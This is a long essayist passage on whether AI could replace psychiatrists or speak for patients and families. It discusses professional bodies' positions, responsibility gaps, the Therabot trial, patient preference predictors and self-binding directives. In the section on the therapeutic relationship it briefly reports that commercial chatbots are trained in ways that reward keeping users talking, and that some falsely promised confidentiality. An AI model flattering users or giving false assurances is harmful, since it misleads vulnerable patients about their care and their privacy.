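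The World Medical Association, which brings together national doctors' organisations, adopted its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* in October 2025. The association wants a licensed physician to "review and retain final authority over all AI outputs before they shape clinical care". It also accepts that AI may carry out "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, as long as people remain accountable. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a program is not working independently if a doctor must review its every output.

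Irish professionals have taken the strictest position. The College of Psychiatrists of Ireland and two bodies for psychologists and counsellors call for a legal ban on AI therapy in *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026). They write that therapists "cannot be replaced or augmented by artificial intelligence". The three bodies represent 14,300 professionals, according to their press release. The word "augmented" makes this statement stricter than the rest of the document, where they accept AI for administration, information and approved therapeutic tools. They were writing about talking therapy, so their position does not settle who should prescribe Beth's tablets.

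Other bodies have set conditions on the use of AI. In its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry asks for regulation so that automated systems do not withhold needed care or "override clinical judgment". The American College of Physicians urged Utah's medical board to oppose autonomous prescription renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows they are safe and effective, with physician oversight in place.

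These organisations agree more on their conclusions than on their reasons. In an FAQ, the American Psychiatric Association calls replacement highly unlikely "any time in the near future" because current AI is limited and the biology of mental illness is poorly understood. Better AI could change that judgment. In the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a work group of psychologists argues instead that the obstacle "is not that the technology is immature". In its view, therapy depends on capacities that only humans have, so no later model would qualify.

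All these bodies represent people whose work AI might take over, so their agreement is not independent evidence, though their reasons may still be good. Psychiatrists are divided about the risks. In the American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), a survey of members, 40% thought AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional methods and 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective.

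### Who answers for a decision that no person made

Suppose a system halves Beth's dose without a clinician's involvement, and she relapses. Its developers never chose a dose for Beth and could not have predicted this one. The hospital ran the system as the developers instructed. Both can truthfully deny having made the decision, and the system cannot be held accountable for it. Gavazzi (2025) points out in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Replace Human Psychologists* that nobody can suspend an AI, fine it or send it for remedial training.

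Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that keep learning while in use. We normally blame people for what they could control or foresee. He argued that if neither the maker nor the user of such a machine could foresee what it did, it would be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be no one else to hold responsible.

One objection is that a hospital can close the gap in responsibility by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever its AI system does. Hospitals already pay for the mistakes of nurses their managers have never met. They can investigate, compensate the patient and change their procedures. A company can correct some mistakes better than a profession can, since one software update reaches every clinic, while retraining a careless doctor helps only that doctor.

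This objection is largely right, but a hospital is usually liable in addition to the doctor. Beth can ask her psychiatrist for an explanation, and a regulator can take away the psychiatrist's licence. With an AI, as Gavazzi notes, liability would fall on developers, vendors and institutions, none of whom have to be licensed mental health professionals. The hospital would owe Beth money if it had been at fault, but nobody with a professional duty to her would have made the decision.

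More importantly, if the hospital is accountable for the system, then the hospital is the party to the care agreement, and the AI still owes Beth nothing. The objection therefore doesn't refute the premise about duties, but that premise supports a narrower conclusion than professional bodies usually draw. It rules out an AI as a party to the agreement, but leaves open whether a hospital could be the party and use an AI to do the psychiatrist's work.

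Gavazzi also worries that one flaw in a widely used system could harm thousands of patients in many places at once, while a bad psychiatrist harms a limited number. A second opinion might not help if the second clinic uses the same software. But an error that recurs in thousands of records is easier to find than one doctor's bad habit, if someone audits the records.

### Judging one patient

Language models tend to give replies that suit most people who might have written a given message. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that this makes them risky for psychiatric patients, who may mean something unusual or interpret the answer in an unusual way. In their example, someone types that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. The natural advice, to call the police or go into hiding, may strengthen a paranoid delusion if he has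 one.

An AI that recognises a delusion still has to respond to it appropriately. A psychiatrist might acknowledge how much the belief matters to the patient, test it gently against reality, or steer the conversation elsewhere. Each can be right for one patient and wrong for another, and the choice depends partly on tone of voice, posture and other signs that are missing from typed text. A patient who says "I'm fine, just tired" could be describing a cold, a side effect or the start of a relapse, or might say it in order to go home.

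A defender of AI could reply that this describes a chatbot with no prior knowledge of the patient. A clinical system could have Beth's full records, months of sleep data and a camera, while a busy psychiatrist has fifteen minutes and a summary. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, report that AI has matched or beaten people on various tests of inferring what others think and feel, and suggest that sensors could one day let it detect muscle tension and tone of voice. Garcia and colleagues believe that developers can reduce the problem of atypical patients but never eliminate it. Psychiatrists will always misread some patients too, so the two should be compared on how often and how badly they do so.

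The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* asked six experts whether a human must always be "in the loop". One of them, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, said yes, and cited a study in which models that did well on multiple-choice questions did poorly in medical conversations. He also expected the models to improve. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the study is weak evidence about later ones and cannot settle the question.

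AI's successes also leave open whether it can judge an individual case as well as a psychiatrist. In some of the general medical trials described earlier, the AI alone outscored the doctors, but those cases had an answer key and did not test psychiatric treatment. There appears to be no published trial comparing psychiatrists with a current system that managed psychiatric medication by itself. To help answer that question, a trial would have to include people with psychosis, last at least two years, and record side effects and detentions as well as relapses. It might need thousands of patients to detect a difference in suicides.

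Hank Greely, another of the Academy's experts, proposes that, for now, those who promote an AI must show that it does at least as well as care with a person involved. If they can prove that sufficiently, he writes, "no humans should be required in the direct use of the AI", although people should still decide whether and how to use it. This is a sensible rule for skill, and it means that the premise about judgment could stop being true. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the therapy chatbot Therabot, thinks that no generative AI can yet safely treat diagnosed mental illness on its own, though he sees autonomous AI therapy as a possible future goal.

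### The relationship as treatment

Psychotherapy seems to work partly through the therapeutic alliance, which is the patient's bond with the therapist and their agreement about what they are trying to achieve. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the quality of this alliance as the most robust predictor of a good outcome in every type of therapy. This doesn't prove that a good alliance causes improvement, because patients who are getting better may think more highly of their therapists.

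Yirmiya and Fonagy explain how the relationship might cause the improvement. People who have had bad experiences often become too mistrustful to learn from others. When a therapist grasps their story and they feel understood, they begin to take in what the therapist tells them about themselves. They can then examine their own and other people's thoughts more flexibly, and try out what they have learned outside the consulting room. This openness is called "epistemic trust", and Yirmiya and Fonagy doubt that software can earn it.

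The best evidence against rejecting AI as a replacement comes from a 2025 randomised trial of the chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth. Its users' depression fell significantly compared with that of people on a waiting list, and they rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial otherwise hostile to chatbots, accepts these results and calls them "unnerving". In another study that Yirmiya and Fonagy cite, independent raters found an AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line staff, even when they knew which were which. Some people also find it easier to confide in a machine, as patients did in the Swedish trial for social anxiety.

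Ruan and colleagues reply that equating this bond with a real alliance is a "category error", because the bond runs in only one direction. They may be right, but this might not affect the outcome if patients improve because they feel understood. To show that a one-way bond is worse, researchers would have to compare AI with human therapists over a long period, not with a waiting list.

There is some evidence that patients care who is listening. People rate the same reply as less reliable and less attuned if they believe an AI wrote it, and in emotionally difficult situations participants chose to wait much longer for a person's reply than take an immediate one from an AI. Yirmiya and Fonagy suggest that human attention is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a person who listens has given up something to do it. These attitudes could change as people get used to AI. A clinic could also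 exploit them by passing off an AI as human, but that would deceive its patients.

A more practical problem, according to the editorial, is that developers train commercial chatbots partly on users' reactions, which rewards replies that keep people talking. A good psychiatrist sometimes has to tell patients what they do not want to hear. This is a strong objection to the products people now use at home, but a hospital could commission a system that contradicts its users when necessary.

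Most of this evidence concerns talking therapy. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) extends the point to drugs, arguing that a psychiatrist needs a strong relationship with the patient and long observation to tell apart conditions such as bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress. This is plausible for a difficult diagnosis, but less convincing for a ten-minute medication review with a doctor the patient has never met.

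Joshua Hatherley concluded in 2020 that an AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no goodwill or sense of obligation towards the patient. He was applying to medicine the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. We are disappointed when a clock we rely on stops, but only someone we trusted can betray us. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy makes a similar point when it describes a model as having "nothing at stake in what happens next".

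Beth might answer that she would settle for reliability. She could trust the hospital and rely on its software, much as passengers trust an airline and rely on the autopilot. That works best where somebody can check the results. When her psychiatrist advises her to stay on the drug, neither of them will know what would have happened otherwise, so she has to judge the advice partly by whether the psychiatrist seems to be on her side. Publishing the system's record with thousands of similar patients would give her other evidence, though it would not show that the advice was right for her.

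### Treatment against the patient's will

In psychiatry, unlike most of medicine, a clinician may force treatment on someone who understands it and refuses. Gavazzi writes that deciding whether to detain a suicidal patient involves considering how soon and by what means they might act, what protects them, and whether the danger lies in sudden impulses or lasting despair. He argues that an AI cannot "genuinely grasp the weight of removing someone's freedom".

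Clinicians who understand detention well still detain people wrongly. One participant in the study by Eisner and colleagues found staff ready to detain them after a misunderstood phone call. A program doesn't lose its temper or fear an inquiry. Researchers could also give it a thousand invented cases that differed only in the patient's race and count how often it recommended detention for each race, which would be much harder to do with every psychiatrist in a hospital.

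These are good reasons to let a program check a clinician's decision to detain, but weaker reasons to let it make the decision. If Beth were detained in England, she could go to a tribunal, where the clinician in charge of her case would have to justify the detention. A language model can also produce reasons on demand, but they may not describe what led to its recommendation. People invent reasons after the fact too, but a doctor who misleads a tribunal risks losing their career. Gavazzi doubts that anyone could make an AI testify under oath.

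If this premise holds, a person must be involved when coercion is being considered, but it does not follow that a person must handle every prescription before then. A hospital could let an AI system manage Beth's tablets and bring in a psychiatrist only if someone considered detaining her. But the psychiatrist would then first meet her when she was most unwell, and would know her mainly through the system's notes. To decide fairly, the psychiatrist should have met her while she was well, so the hospital would need to maintain some human contact throughout.

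### Whether clinicians meet the same conditions

One objection to all the premises is that many clinicians do not live up to them. They misread patients, forget their names and rush, and some threaten detention to get their way. Greely complains that people expect AI to be perfect when they should ask whether it does better than humans. Robert Levenson, a psychologist who also answered the Academy's question, warns that a few horrifying cases involving chatbots will attract attention. He says policymakers should compare how often such cases occur with chatbots and with human therapists.

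The objection holds for skill and relationships. If an AI misjudges patients less often than psychiatrists do, it would make no sense to reject it because it sometimes misjudges them. The objection fails for accountability, because failing to keep a duty is different from being unable to have one. A psychiatrist who ignores Beth has wronged her, and she can complain. That may be little comfort if the complaint takes two years and achieves nothing, but the remedy would be to improve the complaints procedure. Replacing the psychiatrist with an AI would leave her worse off, because an AI cannot owe her anything.

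### When the alternative is no care

The strongest case for replacing clinicians with AI starts from the fact that many patients don't have one. Garcia and colleagues report that parts of rural America have more than 30,000 patients per psychiatrist. *Enjeux éthiques relatifs à la crise de la psychiatrie* (2025), from France's national ethics committee (CCNE), describes saturated services, very long waits, and emergency departments that have become the default way into psychiatric care. Ruan and colleagues put the number of people with a mental disorder at over a billion worldwide, most without adequate support.

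Defenders of replacement argue that these people must choose between an AI and nothing, not between an AI and a good psychiatrist. An AI that is worse than a psychiatrist but better than no treatment would relieve suffering that now goes untreated. They add that those who forbid it usually have doctors of their own, and claim to protect these people by defending a standard of care that these people have never received.

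The general chatbots that people use in place of a clinician may be worse than no help at all. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the use of chatbots for mental health partly to a shortage of providers and to health insurance that leaves people without options. These people already use an AI, often one that no clinician supervises. The editorial on chatbots adds that some have falsely promised confidentiality, while the privacy policies of the companies behind them let those companies reuse what people wrote. If a ban removed the tested systems but left the general chatbots in place, patients would be less safe.

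The Therabot trial supports offering AI to people who have no clinician better than it supports replacing anyone's therapist. It compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is the right comparison for a patient who has nobody but not for one who has a psychiatrist. Even so, the trial tested support for people with depression and similar problems. Therabot did not prescribe, and staff monitored its conversations.

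Garcia and colleagues point out that chatbots hold the most promise where no psychiatrist is available, such as in an emergency at night, but that nobody is there to notice when an ordinary reply has reinforced a delusion. A shortage of doctors does not make the system safer. A patient with mild anxiety may well be better off with an AI than with nothing, but this is far less certain for someone in an acute psychotic episode.

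A shortage can also become permanent because a substitute exists. Suppose that in a county without a psychiatrist, 60 of every 100 people with depression are still ill after six months. With an AI it would be 45, and with a psychiatrist 35. The AI helps 15 people, which is a strong reason to introduce it. But if the county then stops trying to recruit a psychiatrist, it gives up the chance of helping 25. On these invented figures, using the AI alone is better than recruiting alone only if the chance of filling the post is below 60%, and the county would do better still to introduce the AI and keep recruiting.

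Scarcity therefore justifies having an AI do more of the work, provided that somebody can revoke the permission. Garcia and colleagues propose certifying psychiatric chatbots for particular settings, in stages that regulators can reverse. The American Psychiatric Association's blog also leaves room for regulated pilots and calls for human oversight of "higher-risk prescribing decisions", which suggests that less oversight might be acceptable for other prescribing decisions. A limited delegation would specify the AI's tasks, the organisation responsible for them, a person patients can contact, and a date when the permission expires unless the results are good.

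Conditions that make it safe to delegate a task to an AI, like those in Utah's agreement with Legion, tend to exclude people with no access to care. Serving them would require the system to make diagnoses and would involve greater risk. A hospital may also have the right to take a task back from an AI but be unable to do so because its staff have left or forgotten how to perform it. The World Medical Association insists that delegation must not erode the skills that clinicians need when an AI fails.

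### What better technology would change

Better AI could meet the requirement to judge individual cases. It could partly meet the requirement for a relationship with the patient if trials showed that patients did as well with an AI over several years. Anyone who values being cared for by a person for its own sake would still miss something. The claim that no current AI qualifies has to be retested with each generation of models.

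Making an AI more capable would not give it duties or provide an accountable witness. Lawmakers could give AI systems legal personality and insurance, as they did for companies, but this would have the same problem as Utah's idea of licensing an AI. People would have to provide the money, so Beth would still be dealing with an organisation that used an AI.

The remaining requirement is therefore that some person or organisation owes Beth her care, and that a person answers for any use of force. The American Psychiatric Association and the World Medical Association go further and ask that a clinician keep authority over treatment. Their demand depends largely on AI being worse than clinicians at making treatment decisions, or on nobody yet having shown otherwise. That is a good enough reason at present, because the people a mistake would harm are ill and the trials do not exist.

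### If the system were as good as Beth's psychiatrist

Suppose that, after trials, an AI system replaces Beth's psychiatrist. It gives equally good advice and makes no more mistakes than the psychiatrist did. The law allows it to prescribe, the hospital has agreed in writing to take responsibility for it, and only a human can apply to detain Beth. It has a record of every appointment and is available at three in the morning.

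Beth no longer has a psychiatrist who can object when a hospital policy is wrong for her. The World Medical Association expects doctors to keep that independence, but the hospital controls the AI system's settings. If managers wanted fewer admissions and set the system to reduce doses less readily, the change could affect every patient overnight, and nobody would argue Beth's case. The system's good performance in last year's trial would not protect her from the change.

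Beth has also lost someone who shares the risk with her. When her psychiatrist agrees to a lower dose despite misgivings, the psychiatrist takes some professional risk on her and will have to face her and her mother if it goes badly. Beth may value that a lot, but she may not notice this loss if her last four appointments were with four different doctors.

Beth's mother no longer has a person to ring. The system would answer faster and might take better notes, but she could not appeal to its experience of other frightened parents or hold it to a promise to look out for her daughter. If Beth relapsed, the hospital could apologise, but the person apologising would not have made the decision.

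The hospital could restore much of this by giving both women a named clinician who knows Beth, can overrule the system and is free to disagree with the managers, but that clinician would be doing part of the job of the psychiatrist the hospital replaced.

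## An AI that speaks for the family or for the patient

If a hospital replaced Beth's psychiatrist with software, it would have to find expertise and accountability elsewhere. Beth contributes her consent, and her mother contributes daily support and knowledge of what Beth is like when she is well. Her mother also has to live with the result of any decision.

While Beth has capacity, nobody can replace her consent with a prediction, however accurate. A friend who is sure that Beth would lend him her bicycle still has to ask. The psychiatrist can ask her too, and she may give an answer that nobody expected, including her. An AI that speaks for the patient is therefore a serious proposal only when she has lost capacity and somebody has to decide for her. Even then, an AI could not become her surrogate in England, because an attorney for health and welfare must be an adult human. It could only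 offer evidence of her wishes to the people who decide.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

The best-known proposal is the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal, by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler, to 2014. They suggested asking a large sample of people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and recording their age, gender, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would then link these characteristics to the choices people made. When a patient lost capacity, the model would estimate how likely someone like her was to want a given treatment. This would help surrogates who aim to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called "substituted judgment".

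Critics objected that Beth's treatment should not depend on what other women of her age and education want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which Rid and Wendler co-wrote, proposed a version that learns from the patient herself. Developers would further train an existing language model on her emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. They could give her health records more weight than her shopping history by training on those records more often. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how far she would want her family involved, and how sure she would be of both.

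### How often relatives are right

Part of the case for such software is that people predict one another's wishes badly. Researchers test this by asking patients what they would want in an imagined situation and separately asking each patient's surrogate to guess the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) systematically reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those the law would have picked by default, according to a blog summary (Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006)).

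Earp and colleagues call a score of 68% only slightly better than chance, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls it no better than chance. That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. But if 70% of patients would accept a treatment, someone who answered "yes" for every patient would be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. A score of 68% could therefore reflect a good deal of knowledge or almost none, depending on how evenly the patients' answers were divided.

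Discussing the patient's preferences beforehand may improve surrogates' accuracy less than one would expect. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which found a median accuracy of 71%, includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, cites other research in which discussions made no significant difference to accuracy, though they made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know.

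More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment to save or prolong life. Beth's mother might be better at predicting her daughter's choice of antipsychotic because she has heard about its side effects for two years, or worse because she badly wants Beth to take the tablets.

### The first tests of the software

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, Starke and colleagues present what they describe as the first preference predictor built with machine learning. They used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used data likely to appear in health records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted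 more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

The lead over the partners is more impressive than the 70.6%, because both were predicting the same people's answers. The 70.6% is hard to judge without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. The test also covered only one yes-or-no choice, which most participants had never faced.

The personalised version was still unfinished in April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They draw hope from a study in which language models used long interviews with 1,052 people to answer survey questions on their behalf. The models matched the participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy on medical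 questions would be much better than most surrogates manage.

But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, not a measure of the model's accuracy. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a model that did 85% as well would be right 68% of the time, the same figure as for the surrogates. The comparison is rough, since the survey was not about medicine and many of its questions had more than two possible answers. Any predictor's accuracy is also limited because roughly 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

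There appears to be no published test of a preference predictor on psychiatric treatment.

### Whether a correct guess is enough

Some critics argue that a decision made for Beth should rest on her own reasons, which a program cannot appreciate even if it guesses her choice correctly. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives aren't held to this standard. If a husband remembers his wife saying that she would refuse a treatment, doctors take it seriously even if he doesn't know her reasons. This is a good defence of a model that has learned from Beth's own statements, but a weaker defence of the original predictor, which doesn't use anything the patient has said.

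Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. Beth might accept treatment based on her mother's account of her wishes but hate the thought of a program reading her old posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude certain sources in advance. That would protect people who plan ahead, but they are the most likely to have left instructions, which would make the predictor unnecessary.

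Relatives have mixed feelings about patient preference predictors. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, 21 of whom supported the idea. These supporters wanted surrogates to control how doctors used a predictor, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, even if the patient might have chosen differently. Patients may be less attached to their relatives' judgment. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of participants still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want.

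Marchegiani (2026) raises a more practical difficulty in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If Beth wrote in her messages what she thinks of a treatment, the people deciding can read them. If she didn't, the model will still answer in her style, using patterns from its general training data, so a guess about people in general will sound like her. Marchegiani proposes that an AI instead search the patient's writings and show the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context, for relatives and clinicians to weigh.

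This leaves out a middle case, in which forty scattered remarks together suggest that Beth values a clear head more than a calm life, though none of them mentions a drug. A model might find this pattern when a search would find nothing. But her mother could check the model's conclusion only by reading the remarks, so she would need the search as well. To illustrate how their model might justify a prediction, Earp and colleagues imagine it citing a dated email to someone whose father could not communicate after a stroke. The patient says in the email that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state, and his family could read that for themselves.

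### Which Beth the model should represent

Suppose Beth stops her antipsychotic, relapses six months later and loses capacity. She now believes the tablets are poison. The hospital could give her the old drug, which worked but made her gain weight, or a different one that might not work as well.

A model trained on Beth's messages would learn from what she wrote when she was well and complained about feeling slowed down. It would also learn from her first episode, when she wrote that the doctors wanted to harm her, and from soon afterwards, when she was thankful to be home. Someone who is manic and barely sleeping may send more messages in a week than in the previous three months, so the model could learn most from a period when she was unlike her usual self.

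Earp and colleagues want to predict what patients valued when they last had capacity. In psychiatry that time can be hard to identify, because a relapse may build up over weeks. Marchegiani points out that training a model removes the dates and circumstances of what a patient wrote. Developers could sort the messages before training, but somebody would still have to decide when the illness began. If the passages were dated, Beth's mother and psychiatrist could at least compare them with the history of her episodes. They should not disregard everything she wrote while ill, because a complaint that a drug made her hands shake may be true even if the next sentence is about poison.

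It is also unclear whether a program should predict the choice Beth would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. They would give an unconscious patient an injection even if she had a morbid fear of needles. That seems right, but in psychiatry this approach gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which of a patient's wishes reflect her values and which reflect her fears. Beth's wish to manage without the drug could be a settled view about how she wants to live or an early sign of relapse. If a program reported her "authentic" preference, its output would already depend on one of these interpretations, and her family might not notice.

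Beth will probably recover. When clinicians in England decide in a patient's best interests, they must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and whether the decision can wait. They must also consider her past and present wishes and feelings. If the hospital detained Beth under the Mental Health Act, the clinician could legally choose either drug, but would still have good reason to choose one that is easy to stop, and to ask her again in a month.

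Psychiatry is also a better place to test predictors than end-of-life care, because patients can recover. Researchers could record a prediction during an episode and compare it with what the patient said beforehand and what she says afterwards. Her later answer would be imperfect evidence, since she may approve of a treatment only because it went well.

### Instructions from the patient herself

Beth could spare everyone much of this guesswork with an advance directive, but few people write one. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, found two surveys of people with bipolar disorder who could use the formal provisions in English law. About 11% in one and 17% in the other had recorded requests for treatment, while about 10% and 6% had recorded refusals. The review also describes a study in which people with severe mental illness could either write instructions or name someone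 to decide for them. Overall, 76% chose to write instructions, including every participant with bipolar disorder. They wanted to use their own experience to keep control of the illness, which suggests that they might not want to hand that control to an AI.

Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the predictor draft an advance directive for the patient to correct while she is well. If it wrongly predicted that Beth would rather gain weight than risk a relapse, she could cross that out. This seems a much better use of a predictor than consulting it after she has lost the ability to object.

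Most directives help patients refuse treatment or say which one they prefer. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, asks clinicians to give treatment that the patient expects to refuse when ill. It is named after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) explains that the patient can consent in advance to involuntary admission as well as treatment. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). In England, Beth could ask for early admission in writing, but no one could detain her unless she met the ordinary legal criteria.

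Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 565 people who gave their views, 463 (82%) were in favour, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Another 65 (12%) were against, some because they considered their thinking still valid when unwell or feared for their human rights. People on a charity's mailing list may not be typical, and it is easier for them to support the idea than to sign a document that lets a hospital override their objections.

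### Whether an alert may set off a self-binding directive

A self-binding directive helps most early in an episode, before the patient has spent her savings or stopped eating. Relapse software might detect the signs sooner than anyone else. Suppose Beth lives in a country that allows such directives, and writes in hers that the hospital should admit her if her phone predicts a relapse three days in a row, whatever she says at the time. A defender of automatic triggers could argue that the decision is still Beth's, because she chose the rule while she had capacity and the phone only checks whether its condition has been met.

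The directive is meant for when Beth is too ill to decide, but the phone measures her sleep and movements, not her capacity to make decisions. Slightly more than half of the people flagged by the hypothetical tool described earlier would have stayed well. If a cold had set off the alert, Beth would still have capacity and her refusal would count. But in the directive she would already have told everyone to ignore her if she said she was fine and wanted to stay at home, so listening to her might not end the false alarm as it ordinarily would.

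A better sensor would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still need to talk to her, because capacity depends on whether she can understand and weigh the decision in front of her. The alert could do something useful by itself, such as booking her a same-day appointment. A person with the authority to admit her would then have to see her and decide whether the directive applied.

### Software in place of the family

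The most relevant recent study of relatives comes from dementia care. In *CAREMIRROR*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 American caregivers, 11 of them relatives and three professionals. They tried a prototype that tracked their mood, offered them a chatbot and could send a clinician information about how they were coping. The caregivers liked the attention to their own wellbeing and found the prototype easy to use. Some also thought it would help clinicians to see how they were doing, provided somebody followed up.

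The caregivers were more cautious about letting the system communicate for them. One said they would be less honest with the chatbot if it automatically reported to a doctor, and wanted it to ask permission each time. That caregiver also worried that an AI summary might introduce an error into the medical record. A man who had cared for his wife for 18 years wanted answers from a person because the problems were so personal. Shi and colleagues conclude that AI should support communication between caregivers and clinicians but not speak autonomously for the caregivers.

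The interviews support that conclusion only weakly. The participant who spoke most directly about automatic sharing and errors was a professional caregiver, not a relative. And the prototype dealt with caregivers' own wellbeing, so no participant had to say whether an AI should speak for them about the patient's treatment.

As dementia advances, a relative usually has to speak for the patient more and more, whereas Beth can speak for herself nearly all the time. But the worry about honesty may matter even more in her family. Her mother might tell a chatbot that she is exhausted and sometimes wishes Beth lived elsewhere. If it passed the remark on to the clinic, the remark could end up in notes that Beth later asks to see.

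The philosophers Hubbard and Greenblum, whom Earp and colleagues cite, go further than Shi and colleagues' participants. They argue that AI predictors should replace relatives as decision-makers if the predictors are more accurate and less biased. They have a point when the relative's job is to report the patient's wishes. Beth's mother, for example, rates the harm of a relapse twice as high as Beth does, and might in good faith report her own rating as Beth's.

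Even if a program knows Beth's wishes better than her mother does, it would not take over the rest of her mother's role. An app can remind Beth to take her tablets at eight every evening, but her mother can see that she is upset and sit with her. Her mother also has a stake in the outcome, which gives her a reason to keep ringing a clinic that doesn't answer. And if Beth comes home from hospital earlier than her mother thinks safe, her mother will be the one caring for her through the night. The hospital should still ask her mother what she is able to do.

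### Patients who have nobody

Des, an invented 61-year-old patient, has schizophrenia and lives alone. His parents are dead and he lost touch with his sister years ago. If he loses capacity, a predictor would not displace a relative, and even a mediocre one might tell the doctors something about him that they would not otherwise know. Earp and colleagues think patients like him stand to benefit most from predictors.

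*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) also responds to the shortage of reliable human proxies. It describes a prototype called ACPAgent, which 15 participants in four workshops tried to train to represent them in planning their future care. The researchers used the participants' reactions to explore how much independence such an agent should have and how much control people should keep. The study was small and involved no real treatment decisions, so it is more useful for designing AI proxies than for deciding whether to trust them.

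In England, Des could still have a person to speak for him. If he lacked capacity and had no suitable relative or friend to consult, the NHS would have to appoint an independent advocate before giving him serious medical treatment. If the hospital detained him, he would be entitled to a different kind of advocate under mental health law. Either could visit him, read his notes and question the doctors, but might have first met him that week. An AI that searched twenty years of records for what Des had said about each drug could help the advocate a great deal.

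The case for a substitute is strongest for Des, but people without families may also leave the least evidence of what they want. Des has nobody to send long messages to, and most of what exists about him is in notes that staff wrote during crises. A personalised model would have to fill the gaps with what other people want. The need for someone to check it is also greatest for him, because nobody who knows him could tell the doctors that it had got him wrong.

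His care team could start by asking him, while he is well, which drugs he would accept. A nurse could write down his answers, review them with him every year, and ask whether a neighbour or an old colleague would act as his attorney. Software could remind the nurse to have that conversation and help record it. It could also detect that he had not left his flat for four days, but the clinic would still need to send somebody to his door.
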